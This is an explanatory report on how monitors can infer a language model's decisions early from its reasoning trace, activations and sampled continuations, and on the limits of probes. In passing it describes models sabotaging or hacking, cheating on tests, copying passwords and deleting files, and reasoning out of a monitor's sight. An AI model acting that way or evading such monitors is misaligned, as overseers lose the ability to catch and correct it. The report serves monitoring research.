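# What a monitor can infer from the earlier part of a language model's reasoning

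## How a model writes its reasoning and what a monitor can see

A large language model is a computer program trained on a huge body of writing to predict what text comes next. It produces an answer by making many such predictions in a row. Reasoning models are language models trained further to work through a problem in writing before they answer or act. Researchers call this writing the reasoning trace, or the chain of thought. It can contain thousands of words of plans, calculations and revisions.

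Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, pointed to models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" in their reasoning traces while misbehaving. They argued for automated monitors that read the trace and flag suspicious behavior, so that a developer can block the action, replace it with a safer one or review it more closely.

Such a monitor works from what the model has already written, but the model may have reached its answer some time before. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found this in two large models with public weights, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions that mostly call for recall, they could read the final answer from the models' internal state long before the text revealed it. The gap was much smaller on the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond. If harmful actions follow the same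 pattern as the exam questions, a monitor that reads the internal state could stop an agent before it deletes the files. How early the monitor can do this depends on how the model computes each word.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. After "The bank was" it might give 0.30 to "closed", 0.05 to "muddy" and the rest to thousands of other tokens. The software around the model then draws one token according to these probabilities (this is sampling), appends it to the text and runs the model again. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the draw; at temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token. The probability of a whole text is the product of the steps:

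p(The bank was muddy) = p(The) × p(bank | The) × p(was | The bank) × p(muddy | The bank was)

The prefix at a given position is the prompt plus everything the model has written up to that position.

A stack of layers sits between the incoming token and the outgoing probabilities. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer then updates the vector at every position, partly by bringing in information from other positions (called attention) and partly by processing each position on its own. The vector at one position in one layer is called an activation, or hidden state. *Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (Mallagundla and Patel, 2026) reports experiments on two small Google models. One of them, Gemma 3 1B, has 26 layers and 1,152 numbers in each activation, so a trace of a thousand tokens produces about 30 million numbers.

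### The causal mask

Attention in these models lets a position take information only from itself and earlier positions. The causal mask enforces this restriction. In the four-token text "The bank was muddy", it allows the following.

| Activation at | can read "The" | can read "bank" | can read "was" | can read "muddy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The | yes | no | no | no |
| 2. bank | yes | yes | no | no |
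| 3. was | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 4. muddy | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The rule is needed because of how models are trained. Sebastian Raschka, a writer on machine learning, points out that a model in training has the complete text in memory and learns to predict every next token in parallel. Without the mask, the model could copy "was" when predicting it from position 2. This would lower the training error, but copying would fail in use, when the next token does not exist yet.

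Each position computes three vectors from its activation: a query, a key and a value. A score measures how well the query of the reading position matches the key of the position it reads. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard formula, softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M)V, where Q, K and V collect the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and the mask M is minus infinity wherever the position read comes after the reading position and zero elsewhere. Suppose the scores of "bank" against the four tokens are 1, 2, 5 and 3. The mask turns the last two into minus infinity. Softmax exponentiates each score and divides by the total, which gives weights of 0.27, 0.73, 0 and 0, so "was" contributes nothing despite having the highest original score.

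The activation at "bank" is the same whether the sentence continues with "muddy" or "closed", so it cannot encode which kind of bank the writer meant. That information enters at position 4. The activation at position 3 produces the probabilities for the fourth token, so it can give "muddy" a higher probability than "closed" before either word appears. Similarly, an activation early in a trace can contain a forecast of the answer, but only to the extent that the prefix already determines the answer.

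Some language models have no such mask. BERT, an older model for classifying text, reads in both directions. *WeDLM* (2025) explains that in most diffusion language models, which fill in a text out of order, the representation of a token depends on later tokens. The inferences below do not apply to models without the mask.

### Why later text leaves earlier activations alone

*Knowledge Packs* (2026), a paper on preparing a model's memory in advance, includes a short proof by induction that appending text does not change the activations at earlier positions. Before the first layer, a position's vector depends only on its token and its place in the sequence, so later text cannot affect it. At each layer, the mask lets a position draw only on itself and earlier positions in the layer below. If later text leaves those activations unchanged, it also leaves the position's new activation unchanged,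 so the claim holds at every layer.

The keys and values of past tokens never change, so the software stores them in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them, and at each step the model computes only the newest position. When a model writes "wait, that is wrong" at token 900, its activations at token 500 stay the same. The correction exists at token 900 and after, in positions that can attend to the old material and outweigh it. A monitor therefore never needs to repeat a measurement taken at token 500, but that measurement won't reflect the later correction.

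Information in this structure moves forward to later positions and up to later layers. A result that the model computes in layer 10 at one position is available to layer 11 at every later position, even if the model writes nothing about it. Korbak and colleagues observe that information can get from a late layer back to an early one only through a written token. If a chain of dependent steps is too long for the available layers, the model has to write something down and read it back in at the first layer. They conclude that on sufficiently hard tasks some of the reasoning must pass through the trace, though it need not be the incriminating part, or be legible. Shorter computations can stay entirely in the activations.

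Korbak and colleagues cite experimental architectures in which models reason in vectors and take more serial steps between written tokens. If a model feeds these vectors back in as input in place of words, its written text no longer fully records what it computed from.

### Rereading a finished trace

A model processes text in two ways. In *prefill* it reads a given text in one pass, with all positions processed at once, and in *decode* it writes one token at a time. The mask makes the activation at a position the same function of the same prefix in both modes. Someone who has kept the tokens of a trace can therefore feed them back through the model later and recover the activations it had while writing. This is why nearly all the experiments on early decisions can use stored traces, and why Mallagundla and Patel could train detectors on finished text and run them on text the model was still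 writing.

*InferScale* (2026) states as a formal proposition that a replay is equivalent to the original run if both have the same model weights, preceding tokens, position numbering and mask rules. A replay that drops the system prompt, or uses a version of the model that was trained further, produces different activations from the original run.

Even when all of that matches, small numerical differences remain. Computers round numbers, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives the example that (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Graphics processors add in different orders depending on how many tokens and requests they handle together. For a conventional model, the effect on a replay is slight. Patel, Jain and Bhalla (2026), in *A Masked Future Is Not a Hidden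 Future*, ran Qwen3-4B-Base on long texts and on prefixes of the same texts. In ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, the most probable next token differed in 0.015% of cases.

They also found a setting in which later tokens do affect earlier outputs. MXFP8, a fast 8-bit format, rounds each group of 32 consecutive tokens using one shared scale. If a later token in the group has a large value, the scale becomes coarse and a small value at an earlier token can round to zero. The later token then changes the result even though its attention weight is zero. Disagreement rose to 0.416% in this format and fell back to 0.021% with a corrected version of the computation. Others can easily reuse their test for this effect, which is to keep the length of the text fixed, change only the later tokens, and check whether any earlier output changes. In 16-bit arithmetic, none did.

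Mixture-of-experts models are harder to replay exactly. In each layer, a small router sends every token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts, and when two experts are nearly tied, a rounding error can change the choice. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated answers to 2,048 mathematics problems with one software engine and processed them again with another. About 10% of the routers' choices differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. The output probabilities differed more than twice as much as in a comparable model without experts. Recording the original choices and imposing them on the second pass removed most of this extra difference. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS are both mixture-of-experts models, so replaying their traces exactly would require the same precaution.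 An approximate replay may be enough for a monitor that reads broad patterns, but that needs testing.

Running a prompt again may not reproduce the original trace, because one changed token can change everything after it. Thinking Machines asked one model the same question 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses had the same first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". After the engineers fixed the order of additions in the model's computation, all 1,000 responses were identical. A monitor should therefore save the tokens of any trace it may need to examine later, rather than rely on regenerating them from the prompt.

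### Words, activations and fresh continuations

A monitor can use the words of the trace, the activations that produced them, and new continuations that the model writes from a given point in the trace.

A text monitor is a person or model that judges a trace by reading it, without access to the model's internals. Boppana and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text monitor. They gave it a question and the trace so far, and asked it to name the option the trace had settled on, or to reply "N/A" if the text did not yet show one. Allowing "N/A" gave the monitor less reason to solve the question on its own. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, monitors that read the reasoning do far better than monitors that see only actions and final outputs.

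*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways monitoring a reasoning trace can fail: the trace omits the relevant information, the trace includes it in a form the monitor cannot follow, or the trace states it plainly and the monitor still draws the wrong conclusion. A better monitor would fix only the third problem and perhaps some cases of the second. The first may be becoming more common. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, expect OpenAI's models to become harder to monitor through their traces as they scale, in part because models are getting better at reasoning without writing it down. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability".

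Activations can contain information that the model's written reasoning leaves out. To read them, a monitor needs access to the running model or its weights, which developers have and most customers do not, and a tool that turns thousands of numbers into a judgement. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the company's internal monitoring, which uses activation probes as its first layer, followed by a model that acts as reviewer.

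For the third kind of evidence, the monitor chooses a prefix of the reasoning and has the model continue from it many times. If 170 of 200 continuations end in answer B, the model at that point is about 85% likely to answer B. Every continuation starts from the same cached state, so the differences between them come from sampling. The method doesn't require a trained classifier or any interpretation of the prose. But it takes a lot of compute, and Boppana and colleagues judged it impractical for a thorough analysis of very large models or very long traces.

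### Probes and how to score them

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from a model's activations. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability, usually with the logistic function. For example, if an activation has only three numbers, (0.2, −1.0, 0.5), and the probe has weights (1, −2, 0) and constant −0.2, the total is 0.2 + 2.0 + 0 − 0.2 = 2.0. The logistic function converts this to 0.88, so a probe that predicts refusal would give an 88% chance that the model will refuse the request. To find the weights, researchers collect activations from many traces whose outcome they know and adjust the weights until the predictions fit, without changing the model.

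A probe that reads one position works only if that position holds the information, and in a long trace the position may be a comma. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each position in the prefix. Suppose the evidence for answer B at four positions is 0, 0, 3 and 0. A probe on the last position finds nothing. An attention probe with weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1 gets a weighted sum of 2.1. Boppana and colleagues found that single-position probes did little better than chance at predicting the final answer, while attention probes succeeded. They trained the attention probes on prefixes of random length so that the probes could not rely on seeing the end of the trace.

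The usual score for a probe with a yes-or-no target is the AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose three traces that ended in a refusal score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two that ended without one score 0.5 and 0.2. The refusal scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC measures only ranking, so it doesn't determine where to set the threshold for an alarm. It also applies only to the task it was measured on. One of Mallagundla and Patel's detectors was among their best at labelling the topic of a passage, but its confidence separated genuine text from inserted off-topic asides with an AUROC of only 0.54 on one model and 0.51 on the other.

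The point in the trace where a probe takes its reading matters just as much. *Why2Speak* (2026) probed a model for its decision to act or abstain. A quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, the probe's AUROC was between 0.64 and 0.68, barely above the 0.63 of a text-only baseline. At the end of the reasoning it was 0.976, but by then the prefix contained the model's whole written explanation, and the probe may have picked up the decision from that text.

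## What a prefix settles and what it leaves open

A probe that predicts the outcome poorly halfway through a trace may be a bad probe, or the outcome may still be open at that point, in which case no probe could do better. Telling these apart requires knowing how far the prefix has settled the outcome.

### The information limit

An activation depends only on the weights and the prefix. If a model refuses a request in one continuation of a prefix and complies in another, its activations up to the split are the same in both.

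Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. One bit settles a fair coin toss. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, states the limit as an equation:

I(Y; H | θ) = I(Y; T | θ)

Y is what the monitor is trying to predict, H is the full set of activations up to the current position, T is the text of the prefix and θ is the weights. The full set of activations holds as much information about Y as the text does. It can't hold more, because a calculation can't add information that its inputs lack, and it doesn't hold less, because the first layer gives each token its own vector, from which a reader can recover the text. A single activation can hold less, since one vector need not preserve every detail of a long prefix.

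The best possible forecast from a prefix is the outcome distribution, which is the probability of each final answer if the model continued many times from that prefix. Suppose 70% of continuations end in answer A. We can score a forecast of whether the answer will be A by its surprise, which is −log₂ of the probability it gave to what happened. A forecast of 70% has an average surprise of 0.88 bits, compared with 1.00 for a forecast of 50% and 1.10 for 90%. Every forecast other than 70% has a higher average surprise.

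*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) defines an ideal monitor as one that considers every output the model might produce after its reasoning, checks each for the property of interest, and weights the results by the model's own probabilities. The definition applies equally well to a partial trace. If 30 of 100 continuations contain code that cheats on its tests, the ideal monitor reports a 30% chance of cheating. A prefix can also settle whether the property holds while leaving the output open, as when every continuation cheats but with different code.

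### What one token can add

Suppose again that a prefix leads to answer A with probability 0.70. The next token will be X with probability 0.6 or Y with probability 0.4. The probability of A becomes 0.95 after X and 0.325 after Y. These numbers are consistent, since 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.325 = 0.70. The uncertainty about a yes-or-no outcome with probability p is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

| Point in the trace | Chance of A | Uncertainty in bits | Accuracy of the best guess |
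|---|---|---|---|
| Before the draw | 0.70 | 0.881 | 70% |
| After X | 0.95 | 0.286 | 95% |
| After Y | 0.325 | 0.910 | 67.5% |
| Average after the draw | 0.70 | 0.536 | 84% |

The draw supplies about 0.35 bits of information about the answer. No earlier activation contained this information, because the activations before the draw are the same whether X or Y follows. It comes from the random number that the sampling software uses. Someone with the random number generator's seed could in principle predict the draw, but the seed never enters the model. A monitor that waits for this token can raise its accuracy from 70% to 84%, which no improvement to a probe at the previous position could achieve. Waiting reduces uncertainty only on average, since uncertainty rises slightly if the token is Y.

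The average chance of A is 0.70 both before and after the draw. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, show that this holds for any exact forecast of a final outcome, so its next revision can't be predicted from the prefix. Such a sequence of forecasts is called a martingale. This property provides a simple check on a monitor. If a probe reports 70% on many prefixes and its reports typically rise to 80% a paragraph later, the earlier reports were too low, and a better reading of the same prefixes would have corrected them.

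A model's final answer can differ from the answer it would give if stopped partway through its reasoning. Zhou and colleagues tested a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, at 90 points where it already had the correct answer to a mathematics problem. At each point, they inserted a sentence into its reasoning that announced an error and named a wrong answer. When they made the model answer immediately, it was correct in 32.2% of cases. When they let it continue, it was correct in 93.6%, compared with 94.4% without the inserted sentence. A monitor that reads the current answer would have raised about 61 alarms in the 90 cases, nearly all about errors the model later fixed.

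### Forking tokens

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for single tokens that change the outcome in responses from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They took 30 questions from each of seven tasks and generated one response to each question. At every position, they tried up to ten alternative tokens, each with a probability of at least 5%, and sampled 30 continuations from each. They used a second model to extract the final answers and a statistical test to look for sudden changes in the distribution of those answers. Analyzing one response took about a million tokens and cost about $2.

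One question was about an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until token 34, where the model named Mia Sara, who was born in 1967, and the outcome distribution concentrated on her. In a physics question, the model's own equation worked out to 8.9, the correct answer, but the model then wrote "9.8". At that position, the digit 9 had a probability of 54% and the digit 8 had 29%. Some forks were at tokens that seemed unimportant, such as an opening parenthesis in a word problem about electricity use.

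Bigelow and colleagues found at least one sudden change in 63% of responses when the task was to join the last letters of four names, 43% on a broad set of exam questions, and about 30% on two sets of math problems and one set of multi-step factual questions. They found one in 7% of short stories and in no responses when the task was to keep track of a coin. They also considered tokens that a response could have drawn but didn't, looking for any that would shift the outcome distribution by about as much as a change from 50–50 to 92–8. Depending on the task, a response had on average a 13% to 33% chance of reaching its end without drawing such a token.

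Some of these shifts may be smaller than they look. Bigelow and colleagues weighted each sampled continuation by its probability, but sampling already favors probable continuations. This counts probability twice, so a few likely continuations could dominate an estimate. GPT-3.5 also wrote short explanations, while modern reasoning traces are long enough for a model to correct a wrong step. However, *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models typically settle on an answer well before the reasoning ends.

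Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, steered Llama 3.2 3B by adding a vector to its activations while it answered a question about profit and loss. They steered it towards the correct answer, a 3% profit. This often worked until token 114, the fork where the original response said "loss". From there on, the success rate was close to zero. So the model could still have reached the correct answer shortly before the fork, though this is one example from a set of only four questions.

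Uncertainty about the next token is an unreliable sign of a fork, though it takes little compute to measure. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) explains that the uncertainty may be between "company" and "company's", which lead to the same answer. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) chose its branching points by the model's confidence and found that, on a set of competition mathematics problems, 83% of these points were in the middle of a key reasoning step or right after one. Such points are sensible places to look for forks, but only sampling continuations shows whether the answer changes there.

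### When the answer is fixed but hard to read

Greedy decoding means running a model at temperature 0. Nothing is sampled at random, so the prompt and the weights already determine the whole trace, and the outcome distribution puts 100% on one answer. In the example above, the software would always take X.

Knowing that the answer is fixed does little to help a monitor find it. Suppose a prompt gives a starting number and asks the model to apply a cryptographic hash function (a fixed recipe for scrambling data) 500 times, first to that number and then to each result. The prompt determines the final result, but there is no known way to skip the intermediate ones, and a few dozen layers are too few to compute them all at one position. The activation there therefore contains the starting number and the recipe but not the result. The dependable way to learn the model's answer is to let it run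 to the end, and under greedy decoding a single continuation is enough.

Even then, the answer may depend on a close choice between tokens. Rounding differences alone produced Thinking Machines' 80 different texts at temperature 0. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) describes a larger change, in which experimenters weakened a direction in Llama-3.2-3B's activations that favors common words. In one problem, the original greedy response put a comma after "There are 4 friends" and then left out the birthday host. The altered model instead wrote "invited", which had been among the original model's top three choices, then counted the host and got the right answer.

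Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a measure that takes the difficulty of reading into account. They fix a set V of predictors that the reader is able to use, such as all linear classifiers. The usable information that X contains about Y is then

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

where H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average surprise that any predictor in V can reach when given X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it can reach without X. If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. If V is limited, computation can create usable information. Xu and colleagues use encryption as an example. An encrypted message contains everything that the plain message does, but a reader who can't break the code learns almost nothing from it until someone decrypts it.

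The same thing can happen inside a model. Suppose a prompt reports two coin tosses, coded as 0 or 1, and the answer is "yes" if they differ. Together the tosses determine the answer, but a linear probe given only the two numbers does no better than chance, because neither toss on its own favors either answer and no weighted sum separates the two cases. Once a layer has computed whether the tosses differ and stored the result as a third number, the same probe can read off the answer. The layer has added no information to what the prompt contains, only a computation that the probe can't do.

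This is how a probe can beat a text monitor without exceeding the information limit. The monitor has the same text, but to make the same forecast it would have to predict what this particular model will do next. Anwar and colleagues divide a practical monitor's error into an information gap, which comes from predicting the model's outputs badly, and an elicitation error, which comes from judging those outputs badly. Using the monitored model to predict its own outputs removes the information gap.

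The equation at the start of this section assumes that the reader knows the weights. A monitor that doesn't know them has a second use for the activations because, as Denamganaï points out, activations also carry information about the weights, such as signs of a habit that the model acquired in fine-tuning but has not shown in the text.

Experiments do find an advantage for probes, but its size is uncertain. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) predicted from the first reasoning step whether Qwen2.5-3B's final answer would be correct. A probe reached an AUROC of 0.787, which was 0.197 higher than a classifier trained on the words of the same step. However, that classifier only counted words, and the test had only 89 cases.

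Zur and colleagues tested a stronger way to predict outcomes from the text. They trained one linear probe to predict Llama 3.2 3B's outcome distribution from its own activations, and another to predict it from Gemma 2 2B's activations on the same text. On an error measure where zero is perfect, the probe on Llama's activations scored 0.11 and the probe on Gemma's scored 0.19. Always predicting the most common answer scored 0.85. Most of what the probes could predict was therefore available to a different model that had only the text. Gemma's smaller size may explain some of the remaining difference, and the comparison covered only ten questions.

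A poor result from a linear probe doesn't show that the prefix leaves the outcome open. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation can contain a great deal of information in a form that simple predictors can't use. Sampling continuations is a better test. If nearly all of them end in the same answer and the probe still does no better than chance, the problem is the probe or the position it reads.

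### Why early activations contain anything about later text

A language model's basic training rewards it for predicting the next token, so it isn't obvious why an activation should be informative about text much further on. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) compares two explanations. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something it doesn't need at the current position because later positions will use it. In *breadcrumbs*, the model computes only what helps with the next token, and the same features turn out to be useful later. For example, working out that a story is about a detective helps the model predict both the next word and words a page later.

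Pre-caching can develop because training adjusts the weights to reduce the errors at all positions together. An error at token 50 produces a correction that passes back through attention to the calculations at token 20. Wu and colleagues trained a model with these backward corrections blocked, a method they call myopic training, and compared it with an ordinarily trained model. If the myopic model does just as well, breadcrumbs are enough to explain the ordinary model's performance.

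They first built a task that rewards computing values before they are needed. At each position, the model receives a random number x and a switch. It must return x if the switch is off, and the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers if it is on. A two-layer model has difficulty computing ten sines at once, but it can easily compute one at each position and add them up when needed. The ordinary model learned to do this, since a linear probe could read sin(10x) from its first layer at the position where x appeared. With the switch on 30% of the time, the ordinary model's error was 0.003. The myopic model's error was 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 of a model that always returns zero.

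The difference was much smaller on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch and measured its average surprise per token (lower is better). It was 3.28 with ordinary training, 3.40 with myopic training, and 5.33 for a model that could not use earlier positions at all. Most of the benefit of earlier text therefore came from breadcrumbs. The gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with size in a family of models, though the largest had only 2.8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

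Arithmetic depended more on preparation. The ordinary model multiplied four-digit numbers by eight-digit numbers correctly 99% of the time, compared with 26% for the myopic model. When Wu and colleagues padded numbers of up to five digits with extra zeros, the ordinary model's results improved, but the myopic model's accuracy on pairs of five-digit numbers fell from 39% to 5%. They attribute this to the ordinary model using the positions of the zeros to calculate. If so, a model can do useful work during text that looks like filler.

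*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) adds a third explanation, called circuit sharing. A model uses the same weights at every position, so a calculation learned for one position will also run at others where it has no use. In a model trained on moves in the board game Othello, both pre-caching and circuit sharing helped it to represent squares that made no difference to the next legal move. Training on the immediate next move made no clear contribution to representing them.

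An early activation that predicts the final answer is weak evidence of a plan, because it may contain a feature that the model uses to predict the next word, or one that it computes at every position, whether or not it is useful there. These experiments also don't cover the later training of reasoning models, which rewards a whole trace for its result and might encourage more preparation.

### The direction of causation

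Within a single trace, an answer at token 900 can't have influenced the reasoning at token 500, but an inclination at token 100 can have influenced both. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) calls this possibility "hypothesis lock-in". In its simplified account, the model draws an initial hypothesis from the question and then writes reasoning to fit it, assigning a low probability to any text that contradicts it. The reasoning then appears to be the basis for the answer, even though the hypothesis came before both.

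The account needs one correction for the models in this report. Nothing has been randomly drawn before the first token, so the activations can contain a 70% leaning towards A, but not a hidden draw that came out as A. If a model says it has thought of a secret number and someone samples 100 continuations in which it reveals the number, they may name many different numbers, which would mean the model had not picked one when it said it had. The only randomness comes from sampling tokens, so once a token has made one outcome much more likely, anyone with the text can see which token it was.

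Sorting traces by how they ended can make a chance outcome look planned from the start. In the earlier example, 81% of the traces that end in A went through token X, compared with 10% of the rest. But at the position before X or Y, both groups had the same activations. A probe trained at that position gets identical inputs with opposite labels, so the best it can learn is to give A a probability of 0.70.

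The tokens a model has already written also affect what it writes next. Bigelow and colleagues imagine a person who means to say that Billy woke up in a hotel but accidentally says "hole". The person would correct the slip and continue the same story, whereas a language model might go on to tell a story about a hole.

The outcome of a reasoning trace can affect the early steps of later traces only through training. The model's weights reflect how its past traces turned out, so it may prepare early for the kind of answer that training has rewarded. This influence is already in the weights before the current trace begins.

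### Intentions, dispositions and decisions that wait

An agent cleaning up a code repository might have activations that encode a plan to delete an old branch. If it also deletes the branch in nearly every continuation, we can reasonably call this a present intention. A monitor could detect it either by probing the activations or by sampling continuations.

The same agent might have a disposition to copy any password it comes across. If the prefix contains no password, the agent will copy one in almost none of the possible continuations. A monitor may correctly report that the agent has no plan to steal anything, but the agent may still be dangerous. To find a disposition like this, testers have to supply prefixes that contain a password. A probe might detect it from a harmless prefix if the fine-tuning that produced it changed the activations in a recognizable way, but the monitor would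 have to know that pattern from other models or earlier tests.

Other decisions depend on something that hasn't happened yet. Suppose the agent has started a test run and will probably delete the branch if the tests fail. The chance of deletion is

p(delete) = p(fail) × p(delete | fail) + p(pass) × p(delete | pass)

If the tests have a 20% chance of failing, and the chance of deletion is 90% after a failure and 1% after a pass, the overall chance of deletion is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.01, or about 19%. The monitor can measure the 90% and the 1% by inserting each possible test result into the text and sampling the model's continuations. The 20% depends on the code, so if the monitor lets the model make up the test result, it gets the model's guess instead of the real chance. A monitor that has already run the tests can predict deletion better than any reading of the activations, because it has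 information that the prefix lacks.

A user's next message raises the same problem with far more possible results, so a monitor can try only a sample of likely replies. In either case, the monitor can give a more useful warning than "19%", such as telling the software to block the delete command only if the tests fail.

### Models that do not only write forward

Text diffusion models begin with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, often starting with the tokens they are most confident about. Such a model might fill in "the loss is 3%" at the end of a text before the calculation above it, so the answer can shape reasoning that appears earlier on the page. *A Tale of Two Temperatures* (2026) proves a related result for a simplified model of forks. If some tokens the model is confident about come after the fork, writing from left to right leaves more uncertainty at the fork than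 filling in the confident tokens first.

The information limit still applies to diffusion models, but it depends on the generation step rather than the position in the text. The activations at a given step depend on everything the model has filled in by then, anywhere in the text. A monitor therefore has to record the order in which the tokens appeared, and it can't treat an activation as early evidence just because it is near the beginning of the text.

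Other models do some of their reasoning in vectors that they never turn into words. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) studies one that produces "continuous thought" vectors between the question and the answer, and trains probes to look for intermediate results in them. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) trains models to run their hidden states several steps ahead before choosing a visible token. If a fixed calculation produces such vectors from the visible text, someone with the weights can still recompute them, and the information limit still applies. If the software adds random noise, the vectors contain information that the text does not, so a monitor has to save them as the model produces them.

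## Measuring when a model has settled on its answer

To train a probe that detects when a model has settled on its answer, researchers need example traces in which they already know when that happened. They can't reliably tell from the written text. *Concise-9B* (2026) asked a reasoning model for its answer every 2,048 tokens and found that the model would give its final answer long before it wrote that answer down as a conclusion. So researchers have to interrupt the model at many points and ask for its answer.

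The result depends on what "settled" means. An answer is *available* at some point in the trace if the model gives it when asked there, and *stable* if the model also gives it at every later point. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) separates availability from stability for arithmetic problems. The *outcome* is settled if nearly every continuation ends in the same answer. This can happen before the answer is available, as in the earlier hash-function example, where the model can't state the result until it has done the computation.

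### Sampling, forcing and scoring

Sampling continuations estimates the outcome distribution without adding anything to the trace. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) samples 16 continuations from each prefix, using the same settings that produced the original trace. Sixteen is a small number for detecting a settled outcome, because if 10% of continuations would end in a different answer, all 16 samples would still agree 19% of the time.

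*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) gives an example from OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, with 16 completions sampled at each of 128 line breaks in a reasoning trace. In the first quarter of the trace, the model repeatedly got a calculation wrong and corrected it, and its chance of reaching the correct answer moved between 62% and 100%. In a later part, the chance stayed at 100% even where the model was very uncertain about its next token, because it was uncertain only about wording.

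Forced answering takes much less compute. Researchers cut the trace short, add the marker that ends the reasoning and a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and let the model write a few more tokens. Most studies record only the most probable answer, which can hide a large change because an answer looks the same at 55% probability as at 95%. *Self-Commitment Latency* (2026) instead samples five short answers every 30 tokens, which measures agreement with the final answer in steps of 20%.

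If the possible answers are known in advance, researchers can read off the probability that the model assigns to each one instead of having it continue its reasoning to the end. If they test a 3,000-token trace at 100 evenly spaced points, this saves about 1,500 tokens per continuation on average.

| Procedure | Extra tokens for the whole trace | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
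| 16 continuations per point | 2,400,000 | whether the outcome is settled | cost and sampling error |
| One forced answer of 16 tokens per point | 1,600 | whether an answer is available | the added text can change the answer |
| Scoring two answers of 4 tokens per point | 800 | which listed answer the model prefers | needs a list, and depends on its wording |

Researchers may be able to reduce the compute that sampling requires. *Forking Fast* (2026) describes outcome distributions as staying flat or drifting slowly for long stretches, with sudden jumps between them. Within a flat stretch, researchers could pool samples from neighboring positions, but pooling across a jump would blur it.

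Any of these procedures can miss short-lived changes if the test points are far apart. Zhou and colleagues looked for traces that had a correct answer early but ended with a wrong one. In the same 240 traces, they found five when they forced an answer every 1,024 tokens and seven when they forced one every 256.

A token limit can also distort the labels. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) tested a model on a riddle about getting a car to a car wash, where the tempting wrong answer is to walk. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the model settled on a wrong answer in 45% to 95% of its reasoning traces, depending on the condition. Of the 35 traces without a committed answer, 31 had run out of tokens, which made reasoning appear to help. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the rate was 85% to 100% and the apparent benefit disappeared.

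### The text that forced answering adds

Forced answering puts the model in a state it would not have reached by itself. The added words cut off its reasoning, so it has to answer from whatever it has worked out so far. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection-Extraction Gap*, measured this effect by comparing forced answers with eight free continuations from the same prefixes. After the first 10% of the trace, at least six of Qwen3-32B's eight continuations were correct on 70% of a set of math problems, while its forced answers were correct on only 34%. The difference shrank to less than five percentage points by 70% of the way through the trace.

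One problem was 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, which equals −50. All eight continuations got this right, but the forced answer was 50, without the minus sign, until 80% of the way through the trace. In another problem, the model had to apply the function 2ˣ four times, starting from 1, and take the square root of the result, which gives 256. The forced answer was 4, the value after two applications. The gap between continuations and forced answers also depended heavily on the wording of the added phrase, ranging from 39 to 94 points across five phrases.

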